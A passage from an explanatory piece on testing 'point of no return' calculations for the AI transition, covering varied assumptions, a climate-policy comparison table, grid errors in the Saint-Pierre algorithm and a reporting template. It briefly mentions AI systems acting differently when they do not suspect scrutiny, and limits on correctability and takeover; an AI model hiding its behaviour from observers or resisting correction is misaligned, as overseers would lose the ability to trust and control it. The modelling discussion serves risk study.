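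**One test of the result is to vary the tolerated probability of failure.** Two kinds of uncertainty contribute to the probability of failure. Some events are matters of chance, such as whether a malfunction happens this year. Other facts are settled but unknown, such as how an AI system would behave if it suspected nothing. It helps to keep the two kinds separate because more research can reduce only the second.

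Changing one choice at a time isn't enough to test the result, as the coup and the handover in the six-state example showed. With three safe sets and two versions of each of the other three choices, there are 24 combinations, few enough to calculate and print in full.

### The climate calculation as a model

Aengenheyster and colleagues' study of climate policy is a good example of how to report such results, because it never gives a date without the target, policy and probability that go with it. The table starts from their date of 2035 for the slower policy and shows how each choice changes it. "Negative emissions" means removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air towards the end of the century.

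| Target | Yearly rise in renewable share | Chance of success | Negative emissions | Latest year to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 2 points | 67% | No | 2035 |
| 2 °C | 5 points | 67% | No | 2045 |
| 2 °C | 2 points | 67% | Yes | 2042 |
| 2 °C | 2 points | 95% | No | 2022 |
| 1.5 °C | 2 points | 67% | No | No time left |
| 1.5 °C | 2 points | 67% | Yes | 2026 |
| 1.5 °C | 2 points | 95% | No | Already passed |

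The paper came out in 2018, so "no time left" meant that people would have had to start at once. A reader in 2026 can still use the table to find the deadline for the level of risk they accept, without redoing the calculation. Under the slower policy, the table implies that the deadline for a 95 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C passed four years ago, and that nine years remain for a 67 per cent chance.

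The seven extra years in the rows with negative emissions depend on the assumption that people will later be able to achieve negative emissions on a scale they can't yet manage. Plans that rely on future AI systems to solve alignment depend on the same kind of assumption. A modeller can include such a plan as a control, but should show the dates with and without it side by side.

Choosing variables is harder for the AI transition than for the climate. Climate researchers have studied the carbon cycle for decades, so they broadly agree on which quantities to track. There is no comparable agreement about the AI transition, which makes it more important to test the result by adding or removing variables.

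### Numerical errors

Some errors come from the calculation. The Saint-Pierre algorithm works on a grid, and a move from one grid point usually ends between others. To avoid deleting safe states, the algorithm keeps a point if some action leads close enough to a surviving point. The result is an outer approximation, which contains the true kernel and also some states near its edge from which the system cannot stay in the safe set. Counting those states as safe places the point of no return too late.

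Suppose that the grid in the first toy model records dependence only at 0, 2, 4 and 6. From dependence 6 at speed 1, a braking country moves to 7, halfway between 6 and 8, and the algorithm counts this as close enough to 6. The state therefore stays on the list, and so does dependence 4 at speed 2, because braking from there leads to it. Both states are actually doomed. The inactive country is at dependence 4 and speed 2 in year 2, so the coarse grid puts its last chance to brake in year 2, but that chance was actually in year 1.

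A modeller can bracket the error by also running a stricter rule, which keeps a point only if *every* grid point close to the next state survives. In this example, that rule gives year 1. The modeller can also start from a state just inside the calculated edge, follow the best policy with the exact equations and see whether it fails. For capture basins, the error tends to be in the opposite direction.

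An algorithm that works on a grid can miss slow changes entirely. Suppose a population's skill at a critical task starts at 60, the lower limit is 50, and skill falls by 0.3 points at every step whatever anyone does. It drops below the limit after 34 steps. But if the grid points are one unit apart, the point nearest the end of each step is the one where the step began, so the algorithm can treat skill as constant and count the population as safe for ever. This is a serious problem for models of gradual disempowerment. Kittel and colleagues' rescaling of time doesn't help, because it speeds up or slows down all the variables together, which would still leave AI capability moving much faster than human institutions. The modeller needs a finer grid for the slow variable, or steps long enough for it to reach a new point.

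Finer grids soon become impractical as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, a computer that checks a million points a second needs one second for a pass through a three-variable grid (a million points), but more than eleven days for a six-variable grid (a trillion points). Doubling the number of points per variable makes the six-variable grid 64 times as large. A model this large is often run at only one resolution, so nobody knows how much of its answer comes from the grid. It may be better to use a four-variable model whose results can be checked on a finer grid.

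### Reporting the result

The next table is a template for reporting a result, using the dependence model as an example. The check on variables compares constant braking power with braking power that shrinks to zero as dependence approaches 100. The check on controls compares braking strengths of 5 and 10 at the start of the scale. The pace is unknown, with a 50% chance of being at most 10 points a year and a 90% chance of being at most 13. A real study would replace the three limits with correctability, institutional control and no takeover.

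| Braking power | Strength | Required chance of success | Limit 50 | Limit 70 | Limit 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Constant | 5 | 90% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Constant | 10 | 50% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Constant | 10 | 90% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Shrinking | 5 | 50% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Shrinking | 5 | 90% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Shrinking | 10 | 50% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
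| Shrinking | 10 | 90% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

*Last year in which the government can start to brake.*

The dates in the table run from about three months to six and a half years. A modeller who published only the first figure, year 2, would be reporting one answer out of 24. The table also shows that, at even odds, doubling the strength of the brakes gains half a year under any limit if the brakes are constant, and between 0.8 and 1.3 years if they shrink. Below such a table, a modeller should list the indicator behind each variable, the date of the data and the size of the grid.

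A long table can still consist of assumptions in another form. With constant brakes, a starting dependence of $x_0$ and a limit of $L$, the deadline is

$$t = \frac{L - x_0}{v} - \frac{v}{2b}.$$

Anyone can estimate the first term, the date of the breach, by extending a trend line. Only the second term, the time needed to stop, requires analysing what people can do. If the second term is a few months and the first is uncertain by years, the point of no return is effectively a forecast of the breach. The same is true if moving the forecast date of superhuman AI by two years always moves a model's point of no return by two years.

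Extreme kernels are another warning sign. A kernel as large as the safe set often means that the modeller gave people a stop button that works in every state, as Marín and Chaudhary did. An empty kernel may mean only that the modeller left out every control strong enough to matter. If a rule in the model makes a loss permanent, as with the dictatorship in the original six-state example, that permanence can't count as a finding.

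Replacing the data is also a useful test. If figures for a different country, or for the same country ten years earlier, give nearly the same date, the measurements barely affect the result. A harder test is to let a critic choose the inputs from ranges the modeller has already accepted as reasonable. If the critic can move the date from last year to the 2060s, the published date mostly reflects which values the modeller preferred.
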